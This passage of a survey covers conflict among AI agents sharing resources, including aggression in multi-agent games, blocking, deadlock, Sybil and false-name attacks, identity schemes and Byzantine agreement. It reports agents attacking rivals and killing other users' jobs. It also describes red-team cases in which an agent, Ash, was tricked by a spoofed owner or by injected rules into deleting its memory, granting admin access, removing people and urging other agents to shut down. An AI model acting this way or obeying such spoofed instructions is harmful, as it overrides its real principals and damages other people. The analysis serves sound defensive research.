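When apples are very scarce, one agent can pick them all, so removing B shifts apples to A without wasting any. When they are plentiful, A gains nothing from B's absence and has no reason to attack. The harmful case is in between, where A gains a quarter of an apple by removing B and the group loses seven. Attacking in that case is close to the 2005 definition of a rationally adversarial action.

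Agents that gave more weight to future rewards fired more, because removing a rival brings rewards only later. Agents with larger networks also fired more, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival. Most of the settings that posed a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each agent earned more by attacking, whatever the other did, but both earned more if neither attacked than if both did. These agents could not talk, trade or make agreements, so the results describe what rivals learn when firing is their only way to deal with each other.

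*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) later found that removing other agents can sometimes help the group. In its game, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never grow back in a patch that agents have stripped bare. Twelve agents first learned to pick so fast that they ruined the patches and collected less than half of what they had collected when moving at random. They then learned to remove one another for 25 steps at a time. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

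The agents still blocked one another more than was good for the group. Each agent did better with a strategy that used the beam, whatever the others did, but average rewards were highest when seven of the twelve did not use it. When only one agent had a beam, it guarded a small territory and kept the apples there growing while the others stripped the rest of the map. Rewards were more unequal on maps where walls made a territory easy to guard.

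Language models have since written programs for similar games. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a program to run all ten agents in a version of Gathering, then revise it three times. When the feedback included measures of equality and peace, their programs divided the map into territories and did not attack. When it gave only the average reward, the models wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. The harvests hardly differed, at 4.59 against 4.58 apples per step for Gemini and 3.53 against 3.47 for Claude. Both models' task was to raise every agent's reward, so the combat routines reflect poor design more than a conflict of goals.

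In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave two agents a little energy each and no way to get more. Each agent could share its energy or kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, but the two Claude models and three other GPT models never attacked. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7 per cent. The percentages are all consistent with just six trials per model, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The results show that the model and the prompt's wording affect how often agents attack, but they don't give a reliable rate for any model or wording.

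### Blocking that nobody intends

Yang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This makes it harder for other people in the office to meet, although the assistant has no goal that concerns them. To study this effect, the researchers trained assistants in small grid worlds to increase one user's control over what happened next. The assistants could move boxes, which sometimes ended up in the way of a bystander with its own goals.

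The bystander had less control than with a reference assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated grids, depending on the setting. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on the same layouts, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. These percentages are not estimates for real offices, because the grids were designed to bring out the problem and the bystander never adapted to the assistant. Still, a developer may be able to reduce unintended blocking by changing an assistant's objective, without making it less capable.

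Agents can also block one another unintentionally when many of them do the same thing. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Nearly all the requests failed, but a single waiting job can account for thousands of them, so the number of failed requests doesn't measure how much work was lost.

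Suppose ten agents compete for places, and each place goes to the first agent to ask after it becomes free. If every agent asks once a second, each gets about a tenth of the places. An agent that switches to 30 requests a second makes 30 of the 39 requests and gets about 77 per cent of the places. If the other nine copy it, each is back to a tenth, but the system now has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10. Any agent that went back to one request a second on its own would get almost nothing.

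Anthropic points out that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice, even when they have many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of a shared program the same name. When such agents choose among resources, they may crowd onto one and leave others idle.

Agents can complete more jobs when each receives a different private number. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete. Different numbers raised the average from 6.00 completed jobs to 7.25 with a model called Sol, and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. When all nine agents received the same number, the averages were only 5.12 and 5.50. Across all the groups, the most popular resource received about as many requests with different numbers as with a common one, but the agents within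 each group spread out better when their numbers differed. Different numbers did not help Haiku, which chose the same resource every time.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

Paliskara and colleagues tested how much a group loses when each user has a separate agent. Their 77 scenarios covered the computing budget where some agents killed other users' jobs, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue of code changes waiting for tests before a release. In each scenario, they compared a single coordinator agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times.

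| Setting and measure of success | Model | Coordinator | Team that can exchange messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue: share of best possible value | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

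In the fourth setting, one user made a special request about a shared order or booking, and the coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did.

An agent can block others by doing nothing. In one scenario, four users shared a computing budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that language models produce, but their 92 jobs needed 288 million. All the jobs started automatically. When their combined speed was too high, the system discarded some unfinished work, and redoing it used more of the budget. An agent that left its unimportant jobs running therefore used up tokens that important jobs needed.

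In teams of four, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, but in teams of sixteen only 10 per cent did. The lower scores of larger teams were associated mainly with tokens spent on jobs that never finished. When agents could not exchange messages, Opus 5 teams achieved only 7 per cent of the best possible value and Sonnet 5 teams achieved 2 per cent.

However, the gap between teams and coordinators reflects more than blocking. In the clinic, the calendar was full, so an agent had to move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient. Agents did this too rarely, often offering the urgent patient a later day or a place on a waiting list instead. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the teams' success to 95.3 per cent with Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent with Sonnet 5, above both coordinators.

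Agents often overrode one another in the group orders and bookings. At least one edit went against the special request in 65 to 77 per cent of the team runs, depending on the model. The agent that completed the order had often not seen the request. Someone had sent it to that agent in at least 94 per cent of the completed runs, but it had reached the agent's working text in time in only 47 to 67 per cent.

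### When an agent may refuse

If A locks its own garage, B loses a place to park, just as it would if A closed a public car park. The reachable-goals measure is the same in both cases, so telling wrongful blocking from legitimate refusal requires knowing who is entitled to what. A may normally keep others off its own resource, even if they could make better use of it. If the resource is shared, A may use its share but has no right to keep others off the rest.

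An agent may also have good reason to stop a dangerous action on a resource it does not own. If the bridge is about to collapse and A closes it just before B arrives, B cannot reach the market in the next ten minutes. Over the next day, however, B can reach far more places than it could have if its van had fallen into the river. The measure can therefore identify some protective blocks if it covers a long enough period and includes the danger.

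Research on learning agents treats some blocking as enforcement. In one test in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), fourteen agents share apple patches with two newcomers that overharvest, and the recommended solution is to fire at newcomers that come too close to a patch. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), a first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it as having done something others disapprove of. If the agent is hit again while marked, it is removed for 25 steps and loses 10 points.

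Agents can enforce limits on harvesting without removing other agents. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a beam that imposed a fine. They made some agents averse to earning less than others, which gave these agents a motive to fine those that harvested too much. In groups of five, one such agent was enough to increase the total harvest. In a second game, where agents had to clean a river before apples could grow, the same aversion did not increase cooperation.

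An agent can use the beam equally well to guard a patch or to rob a neighbour, so a claim to be protecting something is weak evidence of good intent. A block is easier to defend if it stops only the dangerous action, ends when the danger does and lets the other agent contest it. A public record helps others check whether a block meets these conditions, but it may not deter anyone. The system with the shared computing budget let any agent cancel any job and logged who had done so, but some agents still killed other users' jobs.

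### Quotas, queues and prices

A quota limits how much of a resource each agent can take, which prevents one agent from crowding out the rest. But equal shares may be useless to some agents. In the scenario with 92 jobs, an equal split would have given each of the four users 25 million tokens. One user's job had two stages that together needed about 90 million, so she could not have finished it. Others could have used her tokens for small independent jobs. Letting agents transfer or return unused shares reduces this waste. The system must also be able to identify which requests come from the same agent, or an agent could collect several shares under different names.

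If a queue records each job's first request and ignores repeats, an agent that asks 30 times a second gains nothing over one that asks once. But first come, first served doesn't account for importance. In one of the code-queue scenarios, four changes needed 130 minutes of testing and only 105 were available before the release, so the least valuable change had to wait. The teams merged the more valuable of two changes first in only 19 to 49 per cent of pairs, while coordinators did so in at least 97 per cent. When the agents knew the release manager's priorities and a team lead dropped the last change at the start, the teams reached 97 per cent of the best possible value.

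Prices make an agent weigh its own benefit against the cost of access. At one cent per request, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's experiment would have cost $24,000. A deposit would discourage an assistant from reserving every table in town. But a price deters blocking only if it exceeds what the blocker gains. If A gains 4 by keeping B out of a market and B loses 9, A will still pay a price of 3. Prices also favour agents with more money, which may not have greater needs.

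Briefly blocking an agent can sometimes prevent a longer block. For the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues added a rule that an agent could not check out until it had read its waiting messages. When they reran failed team runs with this rule, the teams honoured the request in 73.1 per cent of reruns with Opus 5 and 62.3 per cent with Sonnet 5, compared with 45.5 and 30.3 per cent when nothing was changed. Allowing only a lead agent to check out did no better than an unchanged rerun.

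### Deadlock, and the lock that nobody releases

Locks can also stop every agent at once. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on a classic puzzle about deadlock, in which agents wait for one another in a circle. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat until somebody puts a fork down.

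When the agents moved simultaneously and could not talk, 25 per cent of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash ended in deadlock, compared with 13 per cent when agents moved at random. The benchmark counts a run as deadlocked as soon as the agents hold all the forks and none has two. An agent could still put its fork down at that point, so some of these deadlocks might have been temporary.

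Instructing alternate philosophers to reach in opposite directions first brought Gemini's deadlock rate to zero in 20 runs. Three rounds of messages before each move did the same, but one round left the rate at 87 per cent. After one round, the agents knew one another's intentions but had not settled who would give way.

A more general rule is to number all the locks and require every agent to request them in ascending order. This prevents deadlock because each deadlocked agent would have to hold one lock while waiting for a higher-numbered one held by the next agent, and the numbers can't keep rising all the way round a circle. A system can enforce the rule by rejecting requests made in the wrong order, so it doesn't have to trust the agents to follow it.

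Ordering does not help if an agent never releases its lock. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes this problem at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Its agents coordinated through a shared file and used locks to avoid claiming the same task. They held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and some failed while holding one. Twenty agents slowed down until they got only as much done as two or three would have.

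A time limit on each lock solves this problem, but the right limit is hard to choose. With a limit of 60 minutes, an agent that crashes after one minute keeps the others waiting for another 59. With a limit of 10 minutes, an agent that needs 12 can finish only if it can save its progress or renew the lock. Unlimited renewal would let a selfish agent keep the lock indefinitely, so the system can allow one renewal and then send the agent to the back of the queue. The system also has to reject changes from an agent whose lock has expired, since that agent may not know that another has taken over.

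Cursor next tried working without locks. Any agent could read the shared state, but its change failed if another agent had altered that state since the first agent last read it. Agents could no longer block others by holding a lock. However, under this rule, an agent that needs an hour for its change may never succeed if others make a small change every ten minutes. Lin found the method simpler and more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes, which he attributes to the lack of a hierarchy.

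Cursor finally had some agents plan the work and others carry out their assigned tasks. Hundreds of agents could then work on the same program with few conflicts. But they all worked for Cursor on one project, so the company could decide which agents would do the planning. Agents with different principals would first have to agree on a planner, and each agent would prefer a planner that put that agent's tasks first.

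## False claims about identity

Quotas and many other rules for sharing a resource among agents with different goals depend on knowing which agent is which. An agent can evade these rules by posing as another agent or as several agents, or by returning under a new name to escape a bad record.

Suppose five delivery firms share a bridge and each has one agent. Only the agent of the firm that maintains the bridge may close it. The five agents set the timetable by majority vote, and an agent that breaks the timetable goes to the back of the queue for a month. If B, one of the other four agents, impersonates the maintenance firm's agent, it can close the bridge without the authority to do so. If B registers four more agents, it controls five of the nine votes. If B is at the back of the queue, it can register under a new name and take a normal place, because the group has recorded the violation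 only under its old name.

Cryptographic signatures protect well against impersonation, but they don't stop an agent from using several names or taking a new one. An agent can create a pair of numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. It signs its messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If the other agents know the maintenance firm's public key, B cannot pose as that firm's agent without stealing the private key. But B can create a hundred key pairs in moments, so valid signatures don't show that two names belong to different agents, or that an apparent newcomer hasn't been there before under another name.

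### Posing as an agent's owner

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested how easily people could mislead agents that had real tools. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, messages and other programs. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, where it could run commands and rewrite its own instructions, which it kept in text files. It also had an email account and access to the chat service Discord, where its owner and other people could write to it. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to find weaknesses. The paper describes eleven cases, including some in which agents disclosed sensitive information.

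An agent called Ash refused a researcher's requests for information about other users and told the researcher to ask its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their displayed name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed the false identity because each Discord account has a number that stays the same when the displayed name changes. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, and it accepted the name and the tone of the messages as proof of identity. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its own name and handed over administrative access.

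The disguise worked so well because Ash was strongly influenced by what its owner said. In another case, a researcher spent more than an hour getting Ash to promise to leave a server, but Ash stayed after the real Chris told it that the server belonged to Ash. Anyone who passes for the owner gains the same influence, and a researcher later used the disguise to have Ash spread a defamatory story.

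The study shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Several researchers tried to pose as the owner and failed before one of them succeeded through a new channel. The participants were looking for failures, and Shapira and colleagues call their experiments simple and "not robust". They also did not follow OpenClaw's security advice against giving untrusted people a direct channel to an agent. An owner who followed that advice would have blocked this route.

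Ash could check who was writing, and did so in the first channel but not in the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent can check it in every channel. This works only within Discord, so an agent that also takes instructions by email would need an equivalent check there, or its owner would have to sign every instruction with a private key.

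### Posing as several agents

Groups often protect themselves against a bad member by relying on several members at once. They might store copies of a file with five members, or give five members the same calculation and accept the majority's answer. If one agent is posing as all five, it can destroy every copy or supply every answer. Douceur named this deception in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and argued that a large group of strangers can't rule it out without a trusted authority that vouches for identities.

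His model favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives within a limited time, nobody can flood the network, and cryptography works. But the agents know one another only through messages. If an agent wants direct evidence that two names belong to two different agents, it has to set a task that a single agent could not do alone.

Such a task can be a puzzle. The tester sends a random number to each name and asks for two more numbers. When a scrambling function combines all three, the result must end in a certain number of zeros. Trial and error is the only way to find the two numbers, so each extra zero doubles the work, but the tester can check an answer with one calculation. If the time limit is short enough, a weak computer can solve only one puzzle.

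Douceur showed that these tests leave several gaps:

- A strong agent can pass more than one test. If the group wants to admit a computer with a fiftieth of the power of B's, B can present 50 names.
- If the tests happen at different times, even a weak agent can present any number of names, because it can solve one puzzle and then start on the next.
- Members may accept a name because enough existing members vouch for it. If five vouchers are enough, five dishonest members can bring in as many false names as they like.
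- If honest members test newcomers at different times, a single weak agent can obtain vouchers for several names. With 100 honest members and five vouchers per name, it can show a different name to each of 20 groups of five. Every member that trusts vouchers will then accept all 20.

In the last case the damage need not stop at 20. Under the same rule, five of those names can vouch for a twenty-first.

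A tester could instead ask the agent behind each name to store a large amount of random data and keep asking for pieces of it. This catches an agent that passed the tests for its different names one after another, because it can't store the data for all of them at once. However, the test works only if the data fills most of an agent's storage, which leaves honest agents little room for anything else.

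Without an authority, then, a group would need members with nearly equal resources, a single coordinated test of everyone at once, and a rule that each identity be vouched for by more members than there are dishonest ones. Douceur considers this unrealistic for a large system. The argument has less force for a small group whose members know one another from elsewhere. It also covers only what a cheat can do, not whether the cheat would benefit. B may be able to present 50 names, but if doing so takes all its computing power and brings it one extra vote that it doesn't need, it has no reason to do it.

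Using a trusted authority to certify identities shifts the problem to that authority, which must make sure that it gives each agent only one certificate. Douceur offers no method for that. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the published papers either recommended certificates from an authority or stated the problem without solving it. Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. Those that count network addresses, for example, depend on the organisation that allocates them, and Douceur warned that a technical change to addresses, made for unrelated reasons, could remove the protection.

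Douceur's tests are meant to check whether two names belong to two separate computing entities. Someone who rents 50 machines and runs a software agent on each will pass every test, because there really are 50 agents. But they all have the same principal and will vote the same way. A group usually needs to count principals for votes and quotas, and no puzzle can show how many there are.

### Bidding under two names

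Extra names help an agent in a vote, but it is less clear what the agent could gain from them in an auction, since it has to pay for whatever it wins under each name.

A combinatorial auction sells several goods at once and lets agents bid on any combination. This is useful when goods are worth more together than separately, such as two consecutive hours on a machine for an agent with a two-hour job. In the standard design, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, each bidder states what each combination is worth to it, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner then pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total value the other bidders get.

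When only one good is for sale, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. More generally, a bidder's own bid affects what it wins, but not the price it pays for a given result. If each bidder uses only one name, no bidder can do better than by stating its true values.

Suppose B values the two hours together at 10 and A values them at 6. A single hour is worth nothing to either. If both bid honestly, B wins and pays 6, the value A would have received without B.

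Now A bids under two names, offering 10 for the first hour as A1 and 10 for the second as A2. The bids total 20, which beats B's 10, so both names win. If A1 had not bid, the highest total for the others would have been 10. With A1 bidding, the total for the others is still 10, all from A2's bid. A1 therefore pays 10 − 10 = 0. A2 also pays 0 by the same calculation, so A gets both hours for nothing. The total value falls from 10 to 6, and the seller's income falls from 6 to 0.

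The payment rule should have charged A for B's loss. It fails because the auctioneer counts A2 as one of the "others" when calculating what A1 owes, so A2's stated gain cancels out B's loss. A1's stated gain does the same when the auctioneer calculates what A2 owes.

A has to exaggerate a good deal for this to work:

| Bid under each name | Each name pays | A pays in total | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
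| 6 | 4 | 8 | −2 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The cheat also has to know something about the other bidders. If a third agent bids 9 for the first hour alone, A1 still wins with its bid of 10, but A has to pay 9 for something it values at 6. False names are safest for the cheat when few others want the goods separately.

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives a milder example, in which the cheating bidder would have won anyway. This bidder values each of two goods at 7 and both at 14, while a rival values the pair at 12. Bidding under one name, it pays 12. Bidding 7 under each of two names, it pays 5 + 5 = 10. The goods still go to the bidder who values them most, and only the seller is worse off, by 2.

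No change to the payment rule can fix this completely. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no combinatorial auction can always give the goods to those who value them most and also make it best for every bidder, whatever the others do, to bid truthfully under one name. The proof assumes that such an auction exists and derives a contradiction, which is easiest to follow with numbers:

1. One bidder wants only the first good and another wants only the second. Each values its good at 7, and a rival values the pair at 12. The two small bidders should win, since 14 is more than 12. Either would also win with a value just above 5, and the auction couldn't charge it more than that value. So neither can pay more than about 5 when its value is 7, or it would understate it.
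2. A single bidder now values each good at 7 and both at 14. By posing as the two small bidders, it would pay at most about 10. The auction must therefore charge it no more than about 10 under its own name, or false names would pay.
3. Another bidder values each good at 5.5 and both at 11. The rival should win with 12. But this bidder can claim a value of 7 for each good, win both and pay about 10 for what it values at 11. It gains by lying, which contradicts the assumption.

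A seller can prevent this problem by giving up some efficiency. If it sells both goods as a single lot and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, a bidder can't lower the price by using extra names. But if two small bidders each value one good at 7, the lot goes to the rival, who values it at 12, and the total value is 2 less than if each small bidder had won one good.

The VCG auction is safe when bidders' values satisfy a condition that Yokoo and colleagues call concavity, which means that adding a bidder to a group never raises the highest possible total value by more than adding the same bidder to a smaller group within it would. A's false bids violate this condition because adding A1 to B alone leaves the highest total at 10, but adding A1 to B and A2 raises it from 10 to 20.

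Concavity holds if the goods are substitutes for every bidder, so that a rise in the price of one never makes a bidder give up another whose price hasn't changed. It holds, for example, when a seller offers identical hours and each further hour is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. It fails when agents need hours in pairs. The auctioneer also has to reject bids that don't meet the condition, even if it believes everyone's real values meet it, because one such bid can make false names profitable for another bidder.

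Yokoo and colleagues study bidders who use extra names. They assume that nobody can bid in the name of another real bidder, so their results don't cover impersonation. They describe false-name bidding as a very restricted form of collusion, but easier to carry out, since a new email address is cheap. An auction that is protected against groups of colluding bidders is not necessarily protected against one bidder with several names.

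### Starting again under a new name

When people can change names freely, they can also easily escape a bad reputation. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who falsely told an online support group that she had an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members discovered the deception, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to others.

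Friedman and Resnick used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to calculate how much a group loses from such escapes. Players meet in random pairs each round. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Everyone can see what each name has done before. After each round, a fixed share of the players leave and new ones replace them.

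If names are permanent, the players can agree to cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. Nobody gains by defecting, and the average payoff is 1. If players can change names freely, a player can defect, get a payoff of 2 and return in the next round as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates.

A group can deter players from cheating and then changing their names by treating newcomers badly. Under what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate but established players sometimes defect against them. If a tenth of a large group leaves each round, then by their formula established players must defect in about 58 per cent of their meetings with newcomers. A player who defects against another established player and changes its name then gains 1 immediately but loses 1 on average in the next round, so cheating brings no net gain.

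Newcomers are harmed, although nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. Each time an established player exploits a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains 1. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff in the group falls from 1 to about 0.95. If a fifth leave, it falls to about 0.89. Even at the lower turnover, a newcomer's expected payoff in its first round is slightly below zero, so an agent that needs the group only once has no reason to join and follow the rules.

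In theory, newcomers could enjoy full trust if everyone threatened to stop cooperating for good after a single defection, because nobody would then want to defect. But one mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than paying dues. Established players have to be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again as newcomers. Transferring something from newcomers to established players creates this difference with the least waste. Having everyone begin with small stakes wastes more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

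Online traders had already begun treating newcomers less favourably than traders with a reputation. Some sellers on the auction site eBay waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but sent goods to established buyers at once. When people traded cards for the game *Magic*, those without a reputation had to send their cards first.

An entry fee has the same effect as dues and wastes nothing if the money goes to the other players. But a single fee may not work when players value money differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee has to exceed 100 to stop a rich player from cheating and returning under a new name. A poor player can expect to gain only about 10 from its time in the group, so it doesn't join.

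These calculations assume that the record of conduct under each name is complete and correct. They also suggest that distrust will do the most harm where agents come and go quickly, such as software agents that exist for a single task.

### Identity schemes for AI agents

It has quickly become common for people to give an agent their own password so that it can act for them, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The service then can't easily distinguish the agent from its user, and it logs everything the agent does as the user's actions. Other agents hold long-lived access keys, which anyone with a copy can use.

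NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to show companies how to do this with existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE. OAuth lets a service give a program a token that grants limited access, so the program doesn't need the user's password. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities. If agents were identified this way, a company could tell from its logs which agent acted and for whom.

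The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a November talk. The notice still described the project as planned. In October, NIST published further guidance, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), on the principles for designing such systems. The US government has no unified identity system across agencies for its own AI agents, according to Doug Cossa, an official quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

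NIST's project starts with agents inside companies, where one organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources for now, although agents with different principals are the most likely to have conflicting goals and a reason to lie about who they are. NIST acknowledges that dealing with consumers' agents is harder, because a company has little or no control over how those agents identify themselves.

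The industry proposal *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) would give each agent a unique, short-lived identity tied to claims that others can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Systems would check this identity at every critical operation. A thief would have little time to use a stolen identity, and a change to the agent's code would be visible.

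However, if an agent has a new identity for every task, it starts each task with no record of its past conduct. The record therefore has to follow the user, and votes and quotas have to be counted per user. *Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (2026), a draft on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, takes roughly this approach. It would trace every agent to a human identity and record what authority that person had delegated. The draft describes a general structure and leaves the technical protocol to others.

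Even a perfect identity scheme can only establish which agent is acting and for whom, not whose wishes the agent is following. In another case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to keep a link to a set of rules that the researcher could edit, then added instructions to those rules. Ash refused about half the time, but after some rewording it complied in every case. It removed people from a server and tried to get other agents to shut down. Any log would have correctly recorded these as Ash's actions.

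Asking the user to approve each important action would help somewhat, but NIST warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. The log would then show that a person approved an action they never considered.

### Accountability without real names

Tying agents to people reduces privacy. If one person's agents shop, book medical appointments and ask questions in a support group under identities that can be traced to that person, anyone who can combine the logs learns far more than any one service needs to know. Friedman and Resnick point out that online support groups for people with AIDS couldn't function without some anonymity, and that whistle-blowers and political dissidents also depend on it.

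A pseudonym can be permanent. Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that accountability usually fails online because people can discard their identities, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", in-person events where each person gets one pseudonym.

Friedman and Resnick suggest a cryptographic method in which a trusted intermediary gives each person at most one permanent pseudonym for each "arena", such as a family of support groups. They explain it with an analogy. A woman writes her chosen pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she hasn't had a pseudonym for this arena before and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies this signature onto the sheet inside, which she can then show to the group. The intermediary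 knows that she has a pseudonym but not what it is. She should wait a random time before using it, because otherwise the intermediary could guess from the timing which pseudonym is hers.

With such pseudonyms, players can cooperate fully without treating newcomers worse at first. Nobody has to use one, but others will distrust those who don't. All of a person's software agents in one arena could act under the same pseudonym. The group could then count votes correctly and remember past conduct without learning who the person was.

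If each support group is a separate arena, a person banned from one can start again in the next. If the whole internet is one arena, a permanent pseudonym reveals almost as much as a real name, because a single slip connects it to everything the person has done. A large arena is also hard on anyone who has made one bad mistake or had their private key stolen.

The intermediary also cannot stop people from lending or selling their pseudonyms. In the auction for two hours, A could pay a friend to bid 10 for the second hour and hand it over afterwards. The gain would still be 6, as with two false names, but A would have to share it with the friend and trust the friend to keep quiet.

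## False data, and how many liars a group can withstand

An agent that uses only one, real identity can still pass on false data. Agents with different principals often have to rely on one another's measurements, votes, calculations and reports that a task is done. An agent that supplies false ones can steer a joint decision without undoing others' work or blocking their actions.

### One false number among five

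Suppose the five delivery agents that share a bridge each measure the height of the river. They average their readings and close the bridge if the mean is above 3 metres. The true readings are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 metres, with a mean of 2.2, so the bridge should stay open. But the agent that read 2.4 also runs a ferry, which earns more when the bridge is closed. If it reports 7.4 instead, the mean rises to 3.2 and the bridge closes. Every metre it adds to its reading adds 20 centimetres to the mean, so it can move the mean to any value on its own.

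The median, which is the middle reading when all five are in order, is 2.2 whether the ferry agent reports 2.4 or 7.4. It stays between 2.1 and 2.2 whatever this agent reports. Two liars among five can't move the median outside the range of the three honest readings, but three liars can set it to any value. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest, also gives 2.2 here.

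These methods lose some accuracy when everyone is honest. If the errors follow a bell curve, the median of 100 readings is only about as accurate as the mean of 64. The methods also treat a correct reading as if it were false when only one agent reports it. If the agent that reports 7.4 has the only gauge upstream, where a flood has begun, the median ignores the most important reading.

### Why three agents can't agree and four can

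The median protects the group only if all the agents calculate it from the same numbers. Suppose the river rises and the four honest readings are 2.8, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.2. The ferry agent reports 1 to the agent at the north end of the bridge and 9 to the agent at the south end. The northern agent gets a median of 2.9 and leaves its gate open, while the southern agent gets 3.1 and closes its gate. Vans that drive on from the north then can't get off at the south end.

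*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) examines when a group can reach agreement even if some members send false information. Generals camped around a city communicate by messenger. Some may be traitors, and the loyal ones must all attack or all retreat. A traitor represents a Byzantine agent, which may send any message, including different messages to different receivers. Such an agent need not be malicious, since a broken sensor can behave the same way.

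The problem reduces to having one general, the commander, reliably send an order to the others. All the loyal receivers must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander gave. To pool their measurements, agents can each take a turn as commander and send their own reading as the order.

No method works for three generals if one may be a traitor. Suppose Anna is the commander and Ben and Cara receive her orders.

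1. If Anna is loyal, she orders both to attack. Cara, the traitor, tells Ben that Anna ordered her to retreat. Ben has to attack, because Anna is loyal.
2. If Anna is the traitor, she can order Ben to attack and Cara to retreat. Cara truthfully tells Ben that Anna ordered her to retreat.
3. Ben receives the same messages either way, so he can't tell who the traitor is. He has to attack in both situations.
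4. By the same reasoning, Cara has to retreat whenever Anna orders her to, whatever Ben tells her. So if Anna is the traitor, Ben attacks and Cara retreats.

More messages between Ben and Cara don't help if the traitor lies consistently. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often lead to errors in this field, and cite a rigorous proof in an earlier paper.

A fourth general, Dan, makes agreement possible. Anna sends her order to Ben, Cara and Dan, and each of them tells the other two what order they received. Each now has three reports of the order and follows the majority, or retreats if there is no majority. If Dan is the traitor and Anna ordered an attack, Ben and Cara each have two reports of "attack" and at most one of "retreat", so both attack. If Anna is the traitor and sends "attack" to Ben and Cara but "retreat" to Dan, all three have the same three reports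 and attack.

### The general bound, and what signatures change

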